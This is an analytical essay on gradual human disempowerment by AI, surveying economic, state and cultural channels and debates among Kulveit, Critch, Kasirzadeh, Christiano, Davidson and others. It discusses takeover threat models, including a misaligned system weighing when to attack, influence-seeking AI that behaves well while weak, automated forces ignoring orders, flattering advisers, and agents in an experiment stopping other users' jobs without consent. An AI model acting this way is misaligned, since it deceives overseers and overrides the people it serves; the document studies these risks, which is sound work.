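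"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates relative disempowerment with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish beside a much larger machine culture that it barely affects. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer follow or benefit from most of what AI systems produce, and competing networks of AI systems might use them in ideological conflicts that people don't understand.

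Of the three systems, culture seems the least likely to be the first over which people lose influence. As long as people have money and votes, somebody will want their attention and will have to offer something they like.

### The state

Governments have needed their citizens' taxes, military service and everyday compliance. Like the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues see this need as a major reason states became more responsive. They also think it helps explain why autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and why both countries became democracies two generations later.

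Even dictators depend on people. Police officers have families among the crowds they face, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. Automated surveillance and weapons would make refusals rarer and could let a government break up protests before they grew. Judges and officials can also bend a rule or question an order. If AI drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might need AI just to find out what the law was.

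Military rivalry and the savings from a smaller civil service would push governments towards AI. Rulers might also like AI officials because they would never take bribes or build their own power base. Life could be pleasant under relative disempowerment, with less crime, better services and continued elections, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, and voters would have little to bargain with. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a nuisance or a threat.

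The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues, citing a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, write that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government uses its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison, which they call "the intelligence curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as the fear that automation could do to advanced economies what natural resources may have done to some exporters.

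*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, takes the comparison with oil states too far when it states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which are fairly rich and spend a lot on their citizens. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, since a government can look after people well while giving them little say. Norway is a problem for any version of the comparison, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive large oil revenues. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run the country. Oil money replaces only taxes, while AI might also replace soldiers and officials.

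### Whose cooperation does the state need?

A small calculation shows how a government's dependence could shift. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, break down a state's budget in a way that makes the two relevant parts easy to isolate:

revenue from income = (tax rate on wages × wages' share of income) + (tax rate on capital × capital's share of income)

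Capital income includes profits, rent and interest. Suppose a country has a total income of 100 and taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. These rates are invented, and the example ignores taxes on spending.

| | Wages are 60% of income | Wages are 20% of income | Wages are 20%, and capital tax rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 16 | 24 |
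| Total revenue | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| Wages' share of revenue | 75% | 33% | 25% |

At the start, a strike by a quarter of the workforce would cost the government 6 of its 32 in revenue, before counting lost profits. After the shift to capital and the tax rise, the same strike would cost it 2 of 32. If five AI companies earned half of all capital income, they would pay 12 in tax, more than all the country's workers combined. A finance minister would then worry more about those companies moving abroad than about a general strike.

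Spreading ownership would help somewhat. Citizens with shares in the five companies would still matter as taxpayers and could vote at shareholder meetings, but they would have no work to withhold.

The government might not see any of this as a crisis. If the economy tripled while the share going to wages fell, revenue would rise from 32 to 72 without a tax increase.

Bastani and colleagues study a much smaller change. In their main scenario for the European Union, capital takes over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. Because labour is taxed more heavily than capital in most of these countries, tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If public services expand with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of the economy's value added. If the government freezes services in real terms, the deficit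 falls by 1.5 per cent. They don't model political power, but their result suggests that automation would give governments a financial reason to let public services fall behind the rest of the economy just as the people who rely on those services were losing their leverage.

### How a repair can move the problem

The three systems can correct one another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can carry harmful influence. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape legislation and attitudes to smoking. AI companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to lobby for laws that allow it, and their lobbying budgets would grow as they succeeded.

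Attempts to protect one system can also put more strain on another. The tax rise in the example could fund a basic income for everyone who lost a job, which would solve the problem of household income. But people would then rely on payments from a state that no longer depended on them. To hold the state accountable, reformers could give voters more direct control over it, but that would make policy more vulnerable to AI-generated persuasion. If the state regulated that persuasion, it would gain power over what citizens hear about the government.

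This argument is strong against anyone who thinks a basic income would solve the problem. It is weaker as a claim that no remedy can work, because some remedies shift less of the burden than others. A monthly payment that ministers can stop leaves people more exposed than land or shares they own outright, though owners still need courts that will enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, but they stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

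Competition between countries makes restraint even harder. A country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge could fall behind one that didn't. People might end up with the least power in the countries with the strongest economies.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a version of this story four years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his version, software that helps managers make decisions turns out to be able to do most of their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and energy start trading mainly with one another because they can close deals faster. Before long they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

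Nobody has much reason to object, because the companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators applying competition law look for harm to consumers and find none. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

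Critch then retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do or banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on who carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If competition drives the process in the same way, shutting down or fixing one company won't stop it, because another will take its place.

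Gradual disempowerment could happen quickly. In one of Critch's scenarios, automated trading organisations go from their first deals to covering the Earth with factories in about two years. Kulveit and colleagues quote his later estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. "Gradual" could therefore mean ten years, which is shorter than some people expect an AI takeoff to last.

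Part of the disaster in Critch's story comes from ordinary misalignment, because his companies run on opaque software whose real objectives differ from what anyone intended. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its user asked, and this claim needs its own support.

### A test with many users and many agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on one part of the case for gradual disempowerment. It tested whether AI agents that each serve one person can leave the group worse off than a single agent that serves everyone. Its 77 scenarios covered four environments. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, patients competed for appointments at a full clinic, programmers shared a queue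 for merging code before a deadline, and groups arranged a joint food order or trip.

The single agent, or coordinator, produced better group outcomes on average in all four cases. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't. A coordinator using the same model achieved 64 per cent. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

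Some failures came from passivity. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In other failures, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, although the runs where this happened usually scored higher. Talking did not always help. In the clinic, silent teams did at least as well as talking teams for four of the five models.

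The experiment supports the idea that serving each user well need not produce a good result for all of them, but it supports the larger argument only a little. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents with one AI coordinator, so the results cannot show whether a group of humans would have done better. Nobody in the scenarios lost influence over time, and many of the failures look like clumsiness that better instructions can fix. In the clinic scenario, clearer rules raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. For groups of four and eight researchers, teams given a lead agent told to prioritise the most valuable work also beat the coordinator.

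Those fixes worked because the experimenters could give orders to every agent. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces in the real world may have no one with that authority. No one has it over the world economy, and appointing a single AI system to coordinate the economy would hand over a great deal of human control in one step.

### Could people lose power and still live well?

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett accepted much of the forecast but denied that it was bad. He compared humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost power as a class, but many of them did not become worse off, and most other people gained. Humans could similarly own land, businesses and investments and trade with AI systems that have different goals, living much as retired people do now. Barnett also thought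 that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, in which case their gains should count too.

The history supports both sides. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned land and had political connections, yet largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Their descendants often live comfortably, as Barnett would expect, but under governments of other humans, who had learned over centuries to live together under shared laws.

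Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked what humans could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could offer their property, which the law would protect. He argued that any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it, because the law protects them. Turner doubted that such laws could bind superintelligent AI and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have used a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats. He also asked what would happen if AI systems earned higher returns on their investments than people did.

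Relative disempowerment becomes absolute disempowerment when the things people need are in fixed supply. Suppose humans own 90 per cent of all wealth and earn 5 per cent a year, while AI systems own the rest and earn 10 per cent, with everyone reinvesting everything. After 47 years, humans are about ten times richer and own half of all wealth. After a century, they are more than 130 times richer and own 8 per cent. They can buy far more manufactured goods than before. But total wealth has grown about 1,500-fold, and if the price of land has kept pace with it, human wealth buys less than a tenth of the land it once did.

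Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, defends a view close to Barnett's in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025). He observes that the typical person already has almost no influence over the economy, technology or government, and is reasonably happy anyway. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so it may not matter much to the voter whether a human or an AI runs a ministry. This describes individuals fairly but leaves out the influence they have as a group. Politicians ignore single voters but fear losing a million of them, and that fear protects every voter. People could lose this protection without anyone noticing a change in their own power.

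The claim about AI interests is harder to assess, because nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. If they do, a future in which they flourish could be very valuable even if humans had little influence over it. If they don't, handing the future to them could produce what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation full of activity with nobody there to enjoy it. Handing over control permanently before anyone can tell whether AI systems have experiences would be a very large gamble.

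Millidge is hopeful about the long run because supporting people would take so few of the available resources. He argues that even a billionth of the stars in space would support trillions of people in comfort, and notes that rich countries already give about 0.1 per cent of their income in foreign aid. AI systems might also respect human property because they relied on property rights among themselves, and because humans would own so little that taking it would hardly be worth the effort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much less hopeful, and writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI controlled the future.

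Their disagreement is largely about competition. Millidge concedes that intense competition among AI systems would slowly eliminate whatever they had set aside for people, but he thinks very intelligent systems could agree to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence because companies and states can't reach that kind of agreement now. Optimism about the outcome requires believing that AI systems will reach one after humans have failed to, and that they will do so before they have eliminated what was set aside for people.

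## Slow damage that ends in sudden collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen from start to finish without any sudden disaster. In other accounts, AI weakens a society over many years, or makes it dependent, and then a shock it would once have survived brings it down within weeks. If these accounts are right, people who disagree about whether a catastrophe would be slow or sudden may be describing different stages of the same one.

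### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to catastrophe. Under what she calls the "decisive" hypothesis, the existential risk from superintelligent AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events. Her main example is a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms build up until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total does.

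A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system that can reach almost every part of the economy at once. It accelerates from the beginning, because each resource the AI acquires helps it to acquire more. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many ordinary AI systems that each cause local trouble, in areas such as banking or the news. The damage spreads from one area to the next and builds up unevenly, with partial recoveries along the way, as society slowly loses its ability to correct itself.

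Some dangers can be described as both gradual and sudden. Kasirzadeh counts the build-up of nuclear weapons as a gradual danger because each new weapon raises tensions a little. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk because a few people with central control could start one on purpose. Both classifications are reasonable, since the stockpile grows over decades and the war could be over in hours.

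### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Propaganda tailored to each person has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals link hacked household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens about as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

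Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that they obstruct attempts to restore order. AI faults that hardly mattered in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

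The scenario explains fairly well why the attack does so much damage. A society with calmer markets and more trust might have got through the same blackouts in a few weeks. But some of the harms listed, such as the engineered pathogens, play no part in the collapse. A long list of harms can make a catastrophe seem likely even when only a few of them help to cause it.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that past civilisations were much less connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example because by the end of 2021 the world economy was larger than it had been before. She could add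 that a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected country to send food, engineers and spare parts. Even so, the survivors might have centuries to rebuild. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophes that aren't existential, and the scenario supports that version much better.

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is an advantage because it shows people what to monitor, and she proposes a network of oversight bodies to do the monitoring. But a realistic description can still be useless for prediction. She leaves open how to set the danger thresholds and which signs would warn that one was near, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

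### Why the damage may stay hidden

Vredenburgh applies the distinction to a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which sets out four ways humanity might survive AI. Technical limits might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, people might ban dangerous AI, AI systems might turn out to be aligned, or safety measures might work perfectly. In the model, a technical limit removes the need for the other three. Vredenburgh objects that such a limit wouldn't remove accumulative risk, because the damage could come from using existing AI everywhere without proper safeguards.

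A ban might also be harder to achieve. Cappelen and his colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring one about. Vredenburgh finds this convincing for decisive risks, but less so for some accumulative ones, where there may be few accidents that could prompt a ban before it is too late. For example, over decades of deregulation banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules. This lending also hid how weak the banks had all become. Central banks now rely on stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a shock before one happens. Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI, though the methods still need work.

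Decisions that look harmless one at a time can also add up. For example, if each of 1,000 uses of AI had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.5 per cent. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid options that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that this principle might rule out all the uses taken together while allowing each one separately. The same problem arises with decisive risks, since each slightly more capable model may add only a little danger.

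### A model of a tipping point

A standard equation shows how slow pressure can cause a sudden fall. It is only an illustration here, and its numbers don't describe any real society:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

The variable x is the society's condition, with higher values being healthier, and dx/dt is how quickly that condition changes. The number r represents background conditions, which support the society when r is positive and wear it down when r is negative. When r is 0, the society can settle at x = 1, which is healthy, or at x = −1, which is collapsed. It can also balance at x = 0, but this balance is unstable, so a slight rise in x leads back to health and a slight fall leads to collapse.

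Suppose the society starts near x = 1 and r slowly falls. The healthy level drifts down while the balancing point rises. When r reaches about −0.385, the two merge and vanish, and x falls to about −1.15. Reversing the last bit of damage won't undo the collapse. The society recovers only once r rises above +0.385, so even returning r to 0 isn't enough.

| Background conditions (r) | Healthy level of x | Sudden drop in x that causes collapse | Recovery rate after a small shock |
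|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | more than 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | more than 0.45 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | more than 0.11 | 0.19 |

Between the first row and the last, the society's condition worsens by 37 per cent, but the largest shock it can survive shrinks by 89 per cent. Someone who watched only its present condition would badly underestimate the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently.

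The last column suggests a possible warning sign. If a small shock pushes x away from its healthy level, the gap closes at a rate of 3x² − 1, evaluated at that level. The rate is 2 at the start, about 0.86 when r is −0.3, and close to zero just before the fall. By the last row, a small shock takes about ten times as long to fade as it did at first. In principle, people could measure how quickly electricity supplies or markets recover from minor disruptions and treat steadily slowing recovery as a warning.

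Recovery times are much harder to interpret in real societies. Power cuts and bank failures differ, and there may be too few of them to show a trend. Recovery could slow for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of electricians. It could also look quick while reserves run down, as it did when banks lent to one another. A large shock might also come before the warning is clear. When r is −0.3, small shocks still fade at 43 per cent of the original rate, but a drop less than half the size that the society could once survive is enough to destroy it.

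In the equation, a large enough improvement in r always restores the society, so a collapse would be permanent only if something stopped people from making that improvement.

### Christiano's two-part story

One candidate, from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, is AI systems that still hold power after the breakdown and act to keep it. His story begins slowly, with AI getting better at reaching goals that people can measure, while much of what they care about is hard to measure. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a politician, but not how to help them work out whether they should. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints. Investors can own more and more on paper while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect.

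For a while, people notice these failures, choose better measures and forbid the worst tricks. Eventually the world becomes too complex for them to find the corrections themselves, so they leave that to AI, which pursues another measurable target. People do get richer for some time, so experts are unsure whether anything is wrong. This part of Christiano's story is close to gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described almost six years later.

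The sudden part begins with AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Like the systems in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would behave well while they were weak, so training might not remove them. Other AI systems could look for them, but those checkers would have to understand more than the systems they checked, and might seek influence too. The correlated automation failure described earlier follows once society depends on automation too heavily to recover. Christiano expects it to come during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, because that is probably when recovery first becomes impossible. Systems that don't seek influence could also fail as conditions became less like those in their training.

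The collapse could also happen quietly. Generals might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would probably try to regain control at once, but if that attempt depended on the same machinery, it could fail in the same way.

Christiano and Kasirzadeh both describe a trigger that strikes a society that can no longer cope. Kasirzadeh's society has visibly suffered for years, while Christiano's might look prosperous until the end. Christiano's story better explains why people wouldn't recover, since they would have to rebuild among powerful AI systems they couldn't remove. But it also has to assume that training produces systems that seek influence, which Christiano found very plausible, though he didn't know how often it would happen. He also thought that if AI improved fast enough, the same problems would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

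### How slow loss could make a takeover easier

Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", thinks the process it describes would increase the risk of an AI takeover, much as a race between developers does. He accepts that the paper says little about this connection. He and Owen Cotton-Barratt described the general pattern in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025). In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens its victim's ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang that bribes police officers and frightens witnesses becomes harder to remove with each success. A spiral can also expose the victim to other threats. HIV damages the immune system, so an otherwise minor infection can become fatal.

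Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt divide the ability to respond to a problem into understanding it, acting on it and cooperating with others. Dependence on AI could weaken all three. Officials who read only AI-written summaries might miss signs of trouble, engineers might no longer know how to run a power grid by hand, and personalised propaganda could turn voters against each other. By the time a takeover attempt came, people might have lost much of what they needed to defeat it.

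In the earlier calculation, a misaligned system valued continued obedience at 0.6 of a successful takeover, so it would attack once its chance of success passed 60 per cent. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent while people run the power stations and chip factories, but 70 per cent once machines run them. The system then has a reason to attack, although it is no more intelligent than before. It also doesn't have to wait for the robots it needs, because people have already built them for commercial reasons.

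Yet gradual disempowerment could also reduce the motive for an attack. A system that gains more influence every year by legal means has more to lose from a failed coup. Suppose a successful coup is worth 1 to the system and a failed one 0. A 70 per cent chance of success is then better than carrying on if carrying on is worth 0.6, but not if it is worth 0.9. Gradual disempowerment therefore makes a takeover easier but not necessarily more likely, and the system might end up in control without ever attacking.

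The possible link also affects how people should add up the risks. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a takeover is 2 per cent if people keep their influence and 10 per cent if they gradually lose it, and that the two futures are equally likely. The overall chance of takeover is then 6 per cent, and preventing the gradual loss would cut it to 2 per cent. An analyst who estimated the two dangers separately could miss this benefit or count the same catastrophe twice.

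### Can anyone test these accounts?

The theory that slow damage ends in sudden collapse can fit almost any evidence, even though each of its explanations is sensible. Its supporters can take worsening AI incidents as a sign that damage is accumulating, and if incidents don't get worse, they can say the weakness is hidden, as it was in the banks. Christiano adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized warning, so the lack of one would not be strong evidence against the theory either.

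Loose categories add to the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. But in the pathway it describes, AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities, which is much closer to gradual disempowerment. Evidence of job losses would support that pathway without showing that society was near a tipping point.

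The accounts suggest different warning signs. If Kasirzadeh is right, then as AI use grows, failures in one sector should spread further into others, and society should take longer to recover from them. Ten years of rapid adoption with only small, brief disruptions would be evidence against her hypothesis, though not conclusive. Christiano's story implies that official measures will improve more than the things they are supposed to measure. Police records might show a steep fall in crime while surveys of victims showed none. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either sign, because people's work could matter less each year even in a country with reliable electricity and accurate statistics.

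Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a related account into three claims to make it easier to examine. The claims are that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. If disinformation alone would cause a country 10 units of harm and a cyberattack alone would cause 20, but the two together would cause 50, their interaction accounts for the extra 20.

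The first claim is the easiest to support. Bales notes that the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and that AI may make such attacks more frequent and more severe. Researchers could investigate the second claim by comparing how well high-trust and low-trust regions cope with similar attacks. No such study could establish the third claim, because a society might still be able to recover even if the interaction were very large.

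Bales aims only to show that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. His account therefore works without a misaligned superintelligence, but only if people keep failing to repair the damage while they still can. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička similarly objects that every feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes the danger worse and nobody pushes back.

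## Would people notice a slow loss of influence and reverse it?

A slow process gives people time to object. If workers, voters and ministers could see their influence shrinking year after year, they would have good reasons to stop it and, at first, the means to do so. This is the most important objection to the idea of a gradual AI catastrophe, and researchers disagree about how much it weakens that idea.

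### Misaligned AI or a powerful few

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that AI may make human labour worthless but doubts that everyone would lose power as a result. He thinks the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining the power that everyone else loses.

He first argues that people own the capital today, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. In the earlier example where humans' share of wealth fell from 90 to 8 per cent in a century, AI systems earned twice the return that humans did. If people could invest through equally good AI, they would earn the same return and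 their share would stay at 90 per cent.

Davidson reasons similarly about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people would still choose what to pay for. People harmed by AI-made culture would visibly do badly, and others would imitate those who were flourishing instead.

None of this protects people who own very little, and Davidson agrees that a small number of owners, executives and officials could end up with extreme power. But he can't see how that small group would lose its power too. He asks for a concrete account of how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would become powerless if their AI systems did what these leaders wanted.

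He worries more about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would need far fewer accomplices. Gradual disempowerment could concentrate power without any plot, because the elite would only have to let competition continue while everyone else lost influence. It could also make a coup easier, because a government that replaced soldiers with AI to save money would have fewer people who might refuse an order.

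Davidson makes a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it offers most people little reassurance. A few dozen people with permanent control of the world could run the kind of oppressive regime that Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

If alignment succeeds, leaders will have superintelligent, truthful AI advisers, and Davidson expects them to ask for advice and get it. A president about to sign away his own authority could ask what would happen next, and so could shareholders before a reorganisation. Wanting to keep their own power would be reason enough to ask, even if they didn't care about humanity. Ordinary citizens could also have AI representatives to look after their political interests.

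He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, which the most distinctive version of the slow story requires. Companies could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those AIs were fairly well aligned, they would probably soon fix the remaining problems. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary takeover.

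Davidson tested his view by building the best case he could against it. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers in several rival blocs. Customers like AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies gradually stop offering AI that is truthful about such things. Eventually even their own executives may have no honest adviser. A minority still hears warnings, but everyone else takes them as an attack. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, which might make it honest elsewhere, and because employees would want the truth for themselves.

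### Whom would the AI serve?

Jan Kulveit replied in the discussion of Davidson's notes that the AI systems inside large institutions will serve the institutions, whatever the people at the top want. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or corporation often serves it more than they control it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

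Kulveit said that if the American government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials may end up rubber-stamping decisions they had no real part in. If the systems serve the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. A president might manage to do so, but a junior minister would find it much harder, because trying to change the goals of AI that serves a whole government would look like trying to capture the government.

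Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems were aligned in this sense. Davidson said he would worry much less about it with such systems, so the two would still disagree if they settled on a definition.

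David Krueger, another co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", thinks people who acted on good advice would lose out to competitors. He imagines two teams, each made up of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Krueger expects Team A to win and its humans to lose control along the way, since AI can simulate in seconds a meeting that would take people hours.

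But B's AI could compete just as hard and leave the humans only the final say over what to do with the winnings. The outcome then depends largely on whether human control sets B back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose A and B start at the same size and A grows by 10 per cent a year. If B loses 10 per cent of its size once and then grows as fast as A, it stays at 90 per cent of A's size. If control holds B's growth to 9 per cent a year, B falls to 83 per cent of A's size after 20 years and 40 per cent after a century. Even at 40 per cent, B might survive unless A used its advantage to destroy it. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for military rivals and weaker for, say, two supermarkets in a country with working courts.

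Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. Krueger imagines someone who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI system takes full control of his domain. Each such deal pressures other people to keep up in the meantime, even if they care about the distant future. This is the best reply to the argument about advisers, because a warning makes no difference to someone who already knows the danger and accepts it.

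David Duvenaud added that people with less power are less able to recover from a loss. A worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, they might not recover from a single theft or bad law that people today would recover from.

### How kings lost their power

Duvenaud and Kulveit both use kings as an example of people who kept their titles while gradually losing their power. A participant in the same discussion objected that the process was far less smooth than that. Charles I of England defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied Parliament and lost his throne. The American colonies rebelled over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining power when Parliament asked, because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted.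 On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in the others, which is much closer to a sudden catastrophe.

The objection is right about the turning points but leaves out much of what happened between them. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual payment, a deal that suited him at the time. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, and the last to dismiss a government was William IV in 1834. These powers lapsed without a battle. George III's bargain resembles the one Krueger describes, since he exchanged a source of independence for a reliable income. But all this came after two revolutions had shown who would win a fight. The British case suggests that a loss of power can be sudden at first and gradual afterwards, a sequence that appears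 in neither side's scenario.

The same participant suggested that books also played a part. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for, because no writer on its own side was as witty. AI systems might similarly persuade people to give up power if they wrote all the best material. But if AI can make anything engaging, people who want to keep control could commission equally good work, perhaps with only 1 per cent of the money. Kulveit is less hopeful because he thinks culture shapes what people want in the first place. He points out that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence the opinions of the world's richest man.

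### Would resistance stop the process or make it sudden?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that nobody pushes back in gradual disempowerment or in Kasirzadeh's scenario. He argues that real societies also produce feedback that holds change back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on strike, gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data. Many of the workers under threat this time are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

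Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He expects the split to vary from place to place. The European Union's labour protections might cushion job losses, while the Communist Party's grip on China allows tighter control over how companies use AI. The United States relies more on voluntary measures. These differences make a uniform worldwide loss of influence look unlikely. If one country kept people in charge and its citizens were visibly better off, others could copy it.

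People's expectations of powerful AI could also change what happens. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expect AI to displace them may act before it does. Jedlička calls this reaction a "social singularity" once it is strong enough to redirect AI development, and he points out that a forecast of disempowerment could then keep it from happening.

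His criticism is sound, but his historical examples are less encouraging than they look. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines. Workers later won protection largely because employers needed their labour and politicians needed their votes. Gradual disempowerment would end employers' need for that labour and might make politicians less dependent on workers' votes.

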